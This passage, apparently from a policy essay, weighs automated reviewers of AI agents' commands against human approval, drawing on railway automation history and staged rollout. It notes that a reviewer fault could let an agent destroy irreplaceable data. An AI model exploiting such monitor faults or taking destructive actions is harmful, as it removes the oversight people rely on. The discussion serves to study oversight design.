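However, the result depends heavily on how many dangerous commands users catch. If they catch 95%, they do better than the reviewer, and waiting does not reduce safety. The calculation also treats every command as equally harmful. A rare fault in the reviewer that let an agent destroy irreplaceable data could do more damage than hundreds of ordinary mistakes, and faults in shared software can affect every customer at once.

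Prior approval can also miss such a fault, as it did at Yokohama. A cautious default can persist too: Metrorail drove its trains manually for fifteen years. An approval process for AI agents could similarly preserve prompts that hardly anyone reads, because nobody has to prove that they work.

Regulators can take a middle course between a long examination and none by approving a system in stages. Washington's commission approved automatic driving on one line before it decided about the others. A developer can similarly limit a new reviewer to a small share of users, and can withdraw it from all of them within hours if it runs on the developer's servers. Early mistakes are therefore less harmful than on a railway, provided that somebody notices them, but OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach.
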